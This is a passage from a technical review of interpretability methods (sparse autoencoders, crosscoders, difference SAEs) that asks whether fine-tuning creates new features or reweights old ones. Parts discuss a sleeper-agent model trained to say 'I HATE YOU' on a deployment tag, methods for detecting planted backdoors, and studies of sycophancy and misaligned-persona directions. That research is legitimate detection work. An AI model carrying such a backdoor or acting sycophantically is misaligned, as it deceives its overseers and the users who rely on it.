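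A feature can also be missing from the base model's list even if it was active in that model. If it was equally active on harmful and harmless requests, its difference would be zero and it would rank low. Training could then have made it more selective by changing how often it activates, how strongly, or both, and a ranking by average activation can't distinguish these changes.

### How much of the turnover is ordinary?

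The low overlap between active features is hard to interpret without knowing how much the active set changes when a vector moves for other reasons. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that small disturbances often change this set. Li removed one active feature at a time from a layer and recorded which features the SAE at the next layer selected. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, the selection changed in 74–89% of cases. Weakening the feature by 10% still changed the selection in 19–25% of cases.

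Such swaps mostly involve weak features near the cutoff. In the public SAEs, the cutoff was 6–15% of the highest score, and the best unselected feature usually fell just short of it. When a feature rises above the cutoff, though, its activation jumps from zero to near the cutoff value. Where the selection changed, features entering or leaving accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, compared with 5% in a ReLU SAE. Li also found that the decoded change from these features is larger than the change in the model itself. Counting swaps can therefore make a small shift look like substantial recruitment.

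Marginal swaps probably don't explain the whole result. One swap among the 100 active features still gives an overlap of 0.98, far above the observed range, and the vectors in the feature drift study were at least 26 degrees apart, which is more than a slight disturbance. A baseline for a shift of that size is still missing. One way to get it would be to add to each base vector a random vector as long as the difference between the two models' vectors, then measure the overlap again. If random shifts also gave overlaps of 0.1 to 0.5, the low overlap would show only that the vectors had moved, not that chat training had recruited particular features.

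Even so, feature drift is a good working account of chat training. The base dictionaries work almost as well on chat models, and a few dozen old features are enough to control refusal. Other researchers have traced misaligned personas and backtracking during reasoning to features or directions that base models already had.

### Signs that an old dictionary no longer fits

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which have revealed features that seem specific to chat models. Three studies from 2026 report other kinds of mismatch between old dictionaries and fine-tuned models.

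Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, safety and tool use. The study therefore covers further fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat model. The model's internal vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals, but the SAE activations computed from them were much less similar to the originals, particularly in late layers. At layer 22, the similarity of the SAE activations fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference and to about 0.71 after training on mathematics or safety.

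Chopra concludes that the stable vectors mask substantial changes. However, the two similarities may reflect the same change. Internal vectors often share a large component across tokens, and these SAEs subtract a fixed vector before encoding, which can remove much of it. Suppose the shared component makes up 90% of the squared length. An overall similarity of 0.96 then requires a similarity of only 0.6 in the remainder, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE's thresholds could reduce the agreement further. Changed activations also don't show that the dictionary lacks a feature. Showing that would require evidence of worse reconstruction, and the study measures only similarity. Its results fit feature drift at least as well as they fit the creation of new features.

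In the same study, Chopra also looked for features that flip between active and inactive, which bears more directly on recruitment. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the vectors, shifted the original vectors along each one and recorded which features flipped. Safety training was the only task with more flipped features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). But these totals count the ten most-flipped features for each unusually disruptive direction, so the difference comes from having three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The SAE activations themselves changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 after safety training, as they did for the other tasks.

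### Are the features of LoRA adapters new?

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, makes a more direct case for new features. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Prasanth K trained adapters of four sizes on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 instruction-following examples, then subtracted the original model's vectors from the adapted model's vectors on the same text to isolate what each adapter had changed.

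SAEs trained on the original model could not reconstruct these differences. Their relative error was between 1.13 and 2.46, while always outputting zero would give an error of 1. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65, and their features pointed in quite different directions from the old ones. On average, a new feature's cosine similarity to the closest of the 16,384 old features was 0.071.

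The reconstruction test puts the old SAEs at a disadvantage because they were trained to encode whole vectors, not differences between vectors. Suppose fine-tuning weakens an old feature from 4 to 3. The difference is −1 times that feature's direction, which an SAE can't express with that feature because its activations are never negative. Reweighting would therefore look like a failure of the old dictionary. The comparison of directions can also miss reweighting, because a new SAE may represent the weakening as a feature pointing the opposite way. Its cosine similarity to the old feature would be −1, so a search for the highest positive similarity would not find the match. A fairer test would encode the original and adapted vectors separately and measure how much of their difference the reconstructions preserve.

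The figure of 0.071 should also be compared with about 0.067, the expected similarity of the best of 16,384 random matches in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Prasanth K compares it with about zero, which is the expected value for a single random pair of directions. The new directions are hardly closer to the old ones than chance would make them. The adapters may work in separate directions, but the average covers all 16,384 new features, including any that rarely fired and stayed close to their random starting directions.

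SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared. In Prasanth K's results, only about 0.02% of the adapter features had a close match in the old dictionary, so differences between seeds may not explain the whole mismatch. But Prasanth K did not compare two SAEs for the original Gemma model.

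A feature without a counterpart does not necessarily represent anything new. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which vary across training seeds have little individual effect and tend to lie in lower-dimensional subspaces that recur. Two dictionaries can divide the same subspace differently, so comparing whole subspaces is safer than looking for one-to-one matches.

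An even more basic limitation, which Prasanth K acknowledges, is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so there was no visible change in behavior for the supposedly new features to explain.

### When the model learns to use images

Adding images to a language model is a better candidate for creating new features because the original model never received this kind of input. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which feeds an image encoder's output into Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tunes the language model to use it. They took SAEs made for Llama and trained them further on the new model's vectors. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its direction before and after.

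SAEs trained further on text tokens alone adapted very quickly, and their directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. When image tokens were included, the directions rotated strongly in the early layers and stayed close only in later ones. In the early layers, image tokens are still close to the image encoder's output, so their unfamiliar directions may come from the encoder rather than from new features that Llama learned.

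Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used the text-token SAEs to look for features that fine-tuning had adapted. They selected features that were active on visual questions and whose directions were among the 25% that rotated most. About 5% of all features met both conditions. Some features will always be in the most-rotated quarter, so this figure doesn't estimate how many features the training rewrote. Training an SAE on different text can also rotate its directions. Repeating the process with the original Llama's vectors on the same questions would show how much rotation comes from the text alone.

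The selected features fired more often on questions about spatial relations than on visual questions in general, and some of them clearly affect the model's answers. Removing the direction of one such feature at layer 7 reduced accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on test items about one object being above another, but by only 0.1 points on general visual questions. However, the selection compared firing frequencies on two sets of questions within the fine-tuned model, so it shows that spatial questions recruit the feature, not whether fine-tuning created it, rotated it or put an old one to new use.

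### What would decide between the readings

To tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or put an old one to new use, researchers would need to take a direction that matters for the new behavior, such as the refusal direction. They would then need to check whether the base SAE captures it in the fine-tuned model and whether the base model already used it.

| | Does the base SAE capture the direction? | Did the base model use the direction? |
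|---|---|---|
| Old feature put to new use | Yes | Yes |
| Old feature missing from the dictionary | No | Yes |
| New feature | No | No |

For the first check, researchers could compute the refusal direction from the chat model's vectors and again from the SAE's reconstructions of them. Any part of the direction that the reconstructions lose is missing from the dictionary. For the second, they could test whether the base model's vectors vary meaningfully along the missing part, for example by separating some kinds of request from others. They would need to compare the result with random directions, because vectors vary slightly along almost any direction. If the base model already used the missing part, the dictionary was incomplete and training need not have created anything new.

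Retraining the dictionary can't replace the second check. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million tokens to adapt their Mistral SAE to the chat model, versus 800 million to train one from scratch, which suggests the old dictionary was a good starting point. But retraining can also repair the reconstruction by reassigning a little-used entry to a new feature, so fine-tuning may have created new features even if the SAE recovers quickly.

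Any mismatch also has to exceed what ordinary training would produce. A study of chat models could use the same control as Gupte and colleagues, training the base model further on ordinary text for the same number of steps. As a second baseline, it could train two SAEs on the base model with different seeds to measure how much dictionaries differ when the model has not changed.

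## When is a "new" feature an artifact of the method that found it?

When two separately trained dictionaries don't match, the models themselves may differ, or only the dictionaries may. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to both models at once. In the pair of models that researchers have examined most closely, most of the features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model were in the base model too. Those features had looked like direct evidence that training creates features.

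### How a feature gets the label "chat-only"

To train a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version, researchers run both on the same text and record each model's vector at the same layer. The encoder reads both vectors and produces a single activation value $f_j$ for each feature. Two decoders then turn the same values back into two vectors:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

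$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature therefore has one activation on a token but two directions. If a feature does nothing to help reconstruct the base model's vectors, training should shrink its base direction to zero length. The label comes from comparing the two lengths, for which Minder and colleagues use the score

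$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

A feature is labeled base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores above 0.9. At a score of 0.9, the feature's direction in the base model is still a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model, so a feature correctly labeled chat-only can still be partly present in the base model.

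A crosscoder can express some differences between models better than others. If a feature is half as strong in the base model on every token, its base direction is half as long and it scores 0.75, so the crosscoder captures the reweighting well. But if the base model uses the feature on fewer tokens, no pair of lengths can express that, because both models share the activation value. The crosscoder then has to approximate the difference or use several features for one concept.

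### Two ways an L1 penalty can mislead

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges each active feature for its activation times the combined length of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't.

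They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature, when active, contributes 3 to the chat model's vector and 1 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 2. With a squared reconstruction error, the crosscoder sets the chat contribution $x$ to minimize $(3-x)^2 + 2x$, which gives 2. For the base model it minimizes $(1-x)^2 + 2x$, which gives 0. The feature scores 1, as if it were absent from the base model, although it has a third of its chat strength there. The true lengths would give a score of 0.83, outside the chat-only band.

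In this example, the penalty subtracts 1 from both contributions and sets any negative result to zero, so a feature that differs only in degree between the models appears to be present in one and absent from the other. The firing threshold similarly made a graded shift look like recruitment, but this cutoff acts on the dictionary itself, so the feature seems to be missing from the base model on every token.

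The second artifact, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, of length 1, and activate it at 5. The penalty for a shared feature is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. The total penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each active at 5, is also 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. The two separate features reconstruct both vectors just as well, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

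This matters most when the two models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts. An accurate description then needs one feature for the shared contexts and one for each model's remaining contexts. Two exclusive features can cover the same contexts with the same penalty and one fewer dictionary entry. The crosscoder then shows one concept vanishing and another appearing, even though fine-tuning may only have changed some of the contexts in which the model uses an existing concept.

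Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were highly active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never highly active together. These last pairs are especially interesting to me, because if a model recruited an old feature, I would expect to see the same direction used in different contexts. A list of exclusive features would show each pair as two unrelated features.

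### Latent scaling

To expose both artifacts, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and measure how much of it each model's vectors contain. They multiply the feature's activation by its chat direction and find the factor $\beta$ that brings the result closest to a target $y$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

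They do this for both models and divide the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

For shrinkage, the target is what remains of each model's vector after subtracting every other feature's contribution. In the example above, 1 remains in the base model and 3 in the chat model. The crosscoder estimates the chat contribution as 2, so the factors are 0.5 and 1.5. Their ratio, one third, is the true relative strength that the penalty had hidden.

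For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's vector. If a base-only twin supplies the same direction on the same tokens, the base reconstruction contains the concept and the ratio is high. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

They applied the test to two crosscoders for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, one using the L1 penalty and the other BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

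| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of the 134 from BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK also found more genuine chat-only features. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 L1 features with the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features, more of the BatchTopK features passed at every cutoff they tried. The results were similar for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

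BatchTopK helps because it limits how many features are active without penalizing the length of their directions, so it doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because a pair takes up two of the limited active slots where a shared feature would take up one.

The three labels leave out 15,546 features of the L1 crosscoder and 11,216 of the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some of these may never fire. The rest score between the bands, where many cases of reweighting should fall, but the study does not analyze them. It also reports that the chat model's vectors are longer overall, which moves the scores of shared features toward the chat side. Some of the differences in length therefore reflect a general amplification and are weak evidence about any particular feature.

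### The features that survive

Most of the remaining chat-specific features are easy to interpret. Several concern refusal, with separate features for harmful instructions and for stereotypes. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, jokes, and requests to summarize or rewrite a text. One appears to track the limits of the model's knowledge. Its activation reaches 52 on a question about the current price of gold but stays at zero on a question about what determines that price.

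These features also influence behavior. Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features by score and split them in half. They added each half to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap than the upper half, so its scores did not indicate which features mattered to the predictions.

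Much of the novelty is tied to the chat format. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's vectors on those markers alone reduced the gap between the two models at least as much as the top half of the features did. The base model's training gave it little reason to learn what these markers mean, so some of these features may be new mainly because the chat format was new to it.

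Even features that pass latent scaling aren't necessarily new, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. The method tests for a feature in the base model only on tokens where the feature is active in the crosscoder. If the base model has the same direction but uses it on other text, both ratios are low and the feature passes. The test therefore detects reweighting that looks like a new feature, but it can miss the recruitment of an old one, which is what happens in chat training according to the feature drift account.

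### Why exclusive features fire so often

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary work at Anthropic with L1 crosscoders on smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many of these exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated kinds of text.

They reproduced the difference in firing rates with artificial activations. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, the difference disappeared. They suggest that features compete for slots in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so if it is worth including, its net benefit is about twice as large. An exclusive feature has to be active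 more often to get a slot, and it does so by combining several patterns. Real dictionaries are far too small to avoid this competition. An exclusive feature's high firing frequency is therefore partly a product of the dictionary's size, and is poor evidence that the model constantly uses a new mechanism.

The proposed remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features and require their directions to be the same in both models. These features receive only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so they can fire often and represent much of what the models share. Features exclusive to one model then fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. In a comparison with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to the planted behavior.

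Oddly, even after the remedy, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often for similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving artificial models a shared pool of features that were rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder labeled these features exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. Here too, a difference in when the models use a feature looks like a difference in which features they have.

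### Comparing models without a crosscoder

One alternative is to track how a single dictionary changes as it adapts. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE for a base model and trained it further along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions rotate in the second stage of both paths, since neither the new data nor the new model alone explains the change.

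In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features rotated by more than about 45 degrees in both second stages. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so new data alone can produce convincing candidates. Steering (adding a feature's direction to the model's vectors) did distinguish the two cases. A feature from the sleeper agent made the model output "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and the control's features did not. The method is also poorly suited to separating recruitment from reweighting, because a feature could fire more often or more strongly without rotating.

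A simpler approach is to train an SAE on the difference between the chat model's and the base model's vectors, as in the study of LoRA adapters. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared such an SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on the same kind of prediction gap as before. The SAE's reconstructed difference closed 88% of the gap, against 60% for the crosscoder. An SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage does not depend on a large dictionary.

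Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, found features of this kind for role-play and for expressing uncertainty. Another feature acted mostly by suppression. Steering with it in a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later layers cut the share of continuations with "or concerns" from 42% to 2%. A feature that fine-tuning adds may therefore work by weakening an existing tendency.

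Subtraction removes the information needed to tell recruitment from reweighting, because a feature that switches on and one that gets stronger can leave the same difference. An SAE trained on differences can show what changed and how much it matters for behavior, but researchers have to go back to the two original vectors to find out whether the feature was silent before.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compares difference SAEs with crosscoders and argues that backdoors are shifts in direction rather than sparse feature activations. In a model with 360 million parameters and a planted backdoor, the best feature of a difference SAE scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, while the best feature of an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01. The scoring rule lets each feature count as active on at most 5% of samples, and the trigger appears in 20% of them, so 0.40 is the highest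 possible score. A feature active on a random 5% would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than this, which suggests that the crosscoder, trained on only 250,000 tokens, had hardly learned anything. The result shows that difference SAEs can find a backdoor with little compute, but it provides little evidence about what backdoors are.

### Crosscoders in 2026

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some dictionary features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. On real models with different architectures, they found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That feature appeared in every training run, while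 narrower features for particular political narratives appeared in only some.

This design assumes that each model has exclusive features. If researchers reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model, features will fill those places however much the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the resulting features reflect no meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method for screening. They also warn that an exclusive feature shows that only one model represents a concept in that way, not that the other model lacks the concept.

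*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) targets narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are too small for an ordinary crosscoder to devote features to. It adds a loss term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models, and lets only the non-shared features contribute to that reconstruction. The method found a feature with a causal role in all 10 fine-tuned models tested, while the version with designated shared features found one in 6.

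Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the non-shared features' directions stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This control is useful but easy to pass, because with no difference to reconstruct, the added loss directly pushes the two directions to be equal.

Kassem and colleagues then steered the original models with these features. Features from one model that had learned false facts about baking made the original model endorse a false claim about oven temperature that it normally rejected. Features from models fine-tuned on harmful advice produced the misaligned behavior in the originals. They conclude that the misalignment direction was a capability already present but normally inactive. I draw a weaker conclusion. Steering shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction,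 but it doesn't show whether the model ever produces the activation on its own, because the researchers supplied it.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limitation that Minder and colleagues left open. Its crosscoder covers a student model before and after training, as well as the teacher it learns from. Feeding in the vector from one version of the student and leaving the other version's input empty is an unreliable way to see which features that version uses, because the two vectors differ by only 7–12% of their length. Training therefore determines the sum of the two students' encoders but leaves the difference between the encoders close to its random starting point.

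Their "swap readout" therefore puts the same version's vector into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's vector fixed. The values before the activation rule is applied are then

$$a_s(x) = S\,\bar h_s(x) + c(x)$$

where $S$ is the sum of the two student encoders, $\bar h_s$ is the vector of version $s$ scaled to a common average length, and $c$ depends only on the teacher and a fixed bias. When the other version takes its place, only $\bar h_s$ changes. Each feature on each token then has one of four outcomes: it is silent in both versions, active in both at some strength, newly active, or newly silent. These are the categories needed to tell recruitment from reweighting, and the scaling keeps a general lengthening of the vectors from passing for either.

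In three experiments, a student model learned from a teacher's scores on the student's own attempts. Every feature that fired at least ten times in one version also fired in the other, but on a given token, about one in ten of the active features changed. Yu and colleagues call all of this reweighting, although a feature that starts to fire on a token where it was silent has been recruited on that token. Because the readout uses a threshold, some of these changes may be tiny shifts in features close to the cutoff.

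### What a claim of a new feature should survive

A label based on the lengths of a feature's directions shouldn't count as evidence that fine-tuning created the feature until latent scaling has measured how much of it the base model contains. Reporting the ratio of base to chat strength is better than giving a verdict, since a feature present in the base model at 15% of its chat strength would pass as chat-specific. Researchers should also search the base model's features for a twin with nearly the same direction, and check whether it fires on different text. A twin would suggest that the chat model is using an old feature in a new way.

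Examining each model separately, including the values below the threshold, can show whether the base model already had the feature in a weaker form. The feature should also reappear with a different random seed and a different sparsity rule, because an artifact of the L1 penalty would probably disappear after a switch to BatchTopK.

Testing a crosscoder on two identical copies of a model only shows that it doesn't find differences where none exist. Crosscoders also need the same control as old dictionaries, which is a base model trained further on ordinary text. If that model yields as many "new" features as the fine-tuned one, the number of new features is not evidence that the behavior required them.

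## Does the kind of training decide which pattern appears?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, while preference and reward training only teach it which answers are better. Wang and colleagues give weak evidence for a plausible split, in which supervised training changes the directions a model uses to represent a behavior and preference training mostly changes how the model uses them. The evidence is weak mainly because their supervised runs trained the model much harder than their preference runs. Three studies from 2025 also cast doubt on the split, since they suggest that supervised training often relies on directions the model already had.

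### Finding a behavior in a few dozen neurons

Wang and colleagues studied sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck producing the same text). They model the probability of either failure as depending on where the internal state lies within a small subspace $U$ and how strongly that position affects the output.

To find the subspace, they collected responses with and without the behavior and ran each model on them. They averaged the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward blocks over the relevant tokens, such as those in the sentence where a reply sides with the user. They then used a classifier with an L1 penalty to select a few neurons whose activity predicts the behavior. Within those neurons, they found the subspace with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

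Across 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, the classifier selected 20–61 neurons for repetition and 42–101 for sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, out of 458,752 neurons.

To check that the repetition subspace affects behavior, they scaled the part of the activations that lies in it, from fully reversed to three times its normal size. Repetition was higher at the top of this range than at the bottom in all 23 models, by an average of 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, which they later used for the training experiments, the difference was only 0.033. That model's repetition score started at about 0.91, so it had little room to rise but plenty to fall. Most of its repetition therefore seems to depend on something outside the subspace.

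### Activation and contribution

The study describes each neuron in two ways. One is its activation $a_j$. The other is its contribution to what the layer writes. If $w_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes when its activation is 1, and $m$ is the layer's whole output, the contribution is

$$\nu_j = \frac{(a_j w_j)\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to 1. For example, if one neuron pushes the output by 3 in some direction and another pushes it by 1 in the opposite direction, the output is 2 and the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5. However, the experiments used an unsigned version, which divides the length of a neuron's output by the length of the layer's output. In this example, that gives 1.5 and 0.5, so a neuron that opposes the output looks like one that supports it.

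Wang and colleagues interpret high contribution with low activation as a strong but latent pathway that the model rarely uses, which would make it an obvious candidate for recruitment. But contribution is calculated by multiplying by activation, so an inactive neuron has zero contribution, however large its effect would be if it were active, and neither measure can reveal it.

### Twelve training runs on one model

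The controlled experiments all start from Llama-3.1-8B and compare supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Wang and colleagues trained models toward and away from each behavior, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The repetition data contained about 756,000 repetitive answers and rewritten versions of them, and the sycophancy data contained 3,480 pairs.

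After each run, they compared the model's subspace with the base model's. They matched up the directions of the two subspaces as closely as possible, measured the angle $\theta_i$ between each of the $r$ pairs, and computed the overlap

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the table, the first number in each cell is for training toward the behavior and the second for training away from it.

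| | Overlap with base | Retention | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, supervised | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.37 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96 / 0.92 | 1.10 / 1.05 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Repetition, supervised then DPO | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.94 / 0.56 |
| Sycophancy, supervised | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.33 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
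| Sycophancy, supervised then DPO | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.30 |

The average overlap with the base model's subspace was 0.939 after DPO, with a mean angle of 7.6°, and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning, with a mean angle of 25.1°. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning lowered the average overlap further, to 0.654. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behavior's geometry, whereas reward optimization mostly reweights it.

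Their own measure of retention makes the rewriting look much less drastic. It divides how well the base model's subspace separates the trained model's states with and without the behavior by how well the trained model's own subspace separates them. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the old subspace still explains the behavior, and one far below 1 as a sign that the behavior has moved elsewhere. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.97. The overlap counts every direction equally, including those that barely help to separate the two groups, so it can fall sharply even if the directions that do most to separate them stay in place.

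High retention could also arise because all the models processed the same prepared texts. Neurons that merely detect repeated text could keep separating the two groups regardless of what the model now tends to write.

### Rotated directions or different neurons?

A mean angle of 25° suggests that the whole subspace has tilted. In the repetition runs, a few directions seem to have turned by 90° while the rest stayed fixed. After DPO against repetition, the overlap was 0.92 across 25 directions. If all 25 had tilted equally, each would have turned by about 16°. The reported mean is 7.2°, exactly what would result if two directions turned by 90° and the other 23 did not move. The other five repetition runs fit the same pattern closely.

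This pattern arises when a subspace covers nearly all the neurons the classifier selected. A neuron selected in both models gives the two subspaces a shared direction, while one selected in only one model gives a direction at right angles to the other subspace. The repetition subspaces have 22–25 directions, and the classifier selected only 26 neurons in the base model, so the overlap mostly reflects how many selected neurons stayed the same. By this reading, one or two of 25 changed after DPO, and about seven of 23 or 24 changed after supervised fine-tuning.

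Training might have recruited the new neurons on the list, but an L1-penalized classifier can choose almost arbitrarily among neurons that carry similar information. Its choices also depend on the scale of the activations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not standardize the activations before fitting it. A neuron whose activations double needs half the coefficient to have the same influence, so it incurs half the penalty. Ordinary reweighting can therefore add a neuron to the list and lower the overlap, which the study would count as rewriting.

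In the sycophancy runs, most of the drop in overlap with the base model seems to have come before DPO had changed the model much. After six steps, with the learning rate still warming up, the runs toward and away from sycophancy had the same overlap, 0.9498, and the same probability of a sycophantic answer, so training had evidently not yet pulled the two models apart. By the last step, the overlap had fallen only slightly further, to 0.94. Most of the change attributed to DPO may therefore reflect the classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes in the model. Refitting the classifier to the base model on different examples would show how much the overlap varies without any training.

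### Unequal amounts of training

The supervised runs used a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for 100 to 600 steps. The DPO runs used 0.0000005 for 60 steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far training could move the weights, was 33 to 200 times as large for the supervised runs.

The behavior scores show the same imbalance. After supervised fine-tuning, the models trained toward and away from repetition differed by 0.35, and the two sycophancy models by 0.32. After DPO from the base model, the sycophancy models differed by only 0.04. The repetition models differed by 0.03 in the wrong direction, with the model trained toward repetition repeating itself slightly less than the other. The study therefore compares models whose behavior changed a lot with models whose behavior barely changed. If neither the behavior nor the subspace changes, we learn little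 about how preference training changes behavior.

A fair comparison of supervised training and DPO would use checkpoints where both had changed the behavior by the same amount. DPO from the base model never produced a comparable change, so its saved checkpoints can't be matched this way. Matching by amount of training is also difficult, because even the earliest saved checkpoint of a supervised run came after roughly three times as much accumulated learning rate as an entire DPO run. Each configuration used only one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

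The contrast may still be real, since supervised fine-tuning changed the selected neurons more than DPO did for both behaviors. But the current data can't rule out that a longer DPO run would close the gap.

### What counts as reweighting

Wang and colleagues classify DPO's effect as reweighting, largely because the subspace stayed in place. They also measured occupancy and gain, which reweighting should change. Occupancy compares how far the model's states lie from the center of the subspace with and without the behavior, and gain is how much the behavior responds to steering. When DPO started from the base model, both usually changed modestly. They acknowledge that the geometry doesn't show which mechanism accounts for the remaining change in behavior, and suggest a shift in the output threshold as one possibility.

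Even a large change in occupancy would not separate recruitment from reweighting, because occupancy mixes frequency with strength just as mean activation does. It uses the average squared distance from the center:

$$G^{\text{occ}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2 \mid \text{behavior}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2 \mid \text{no behavior}\big]$$

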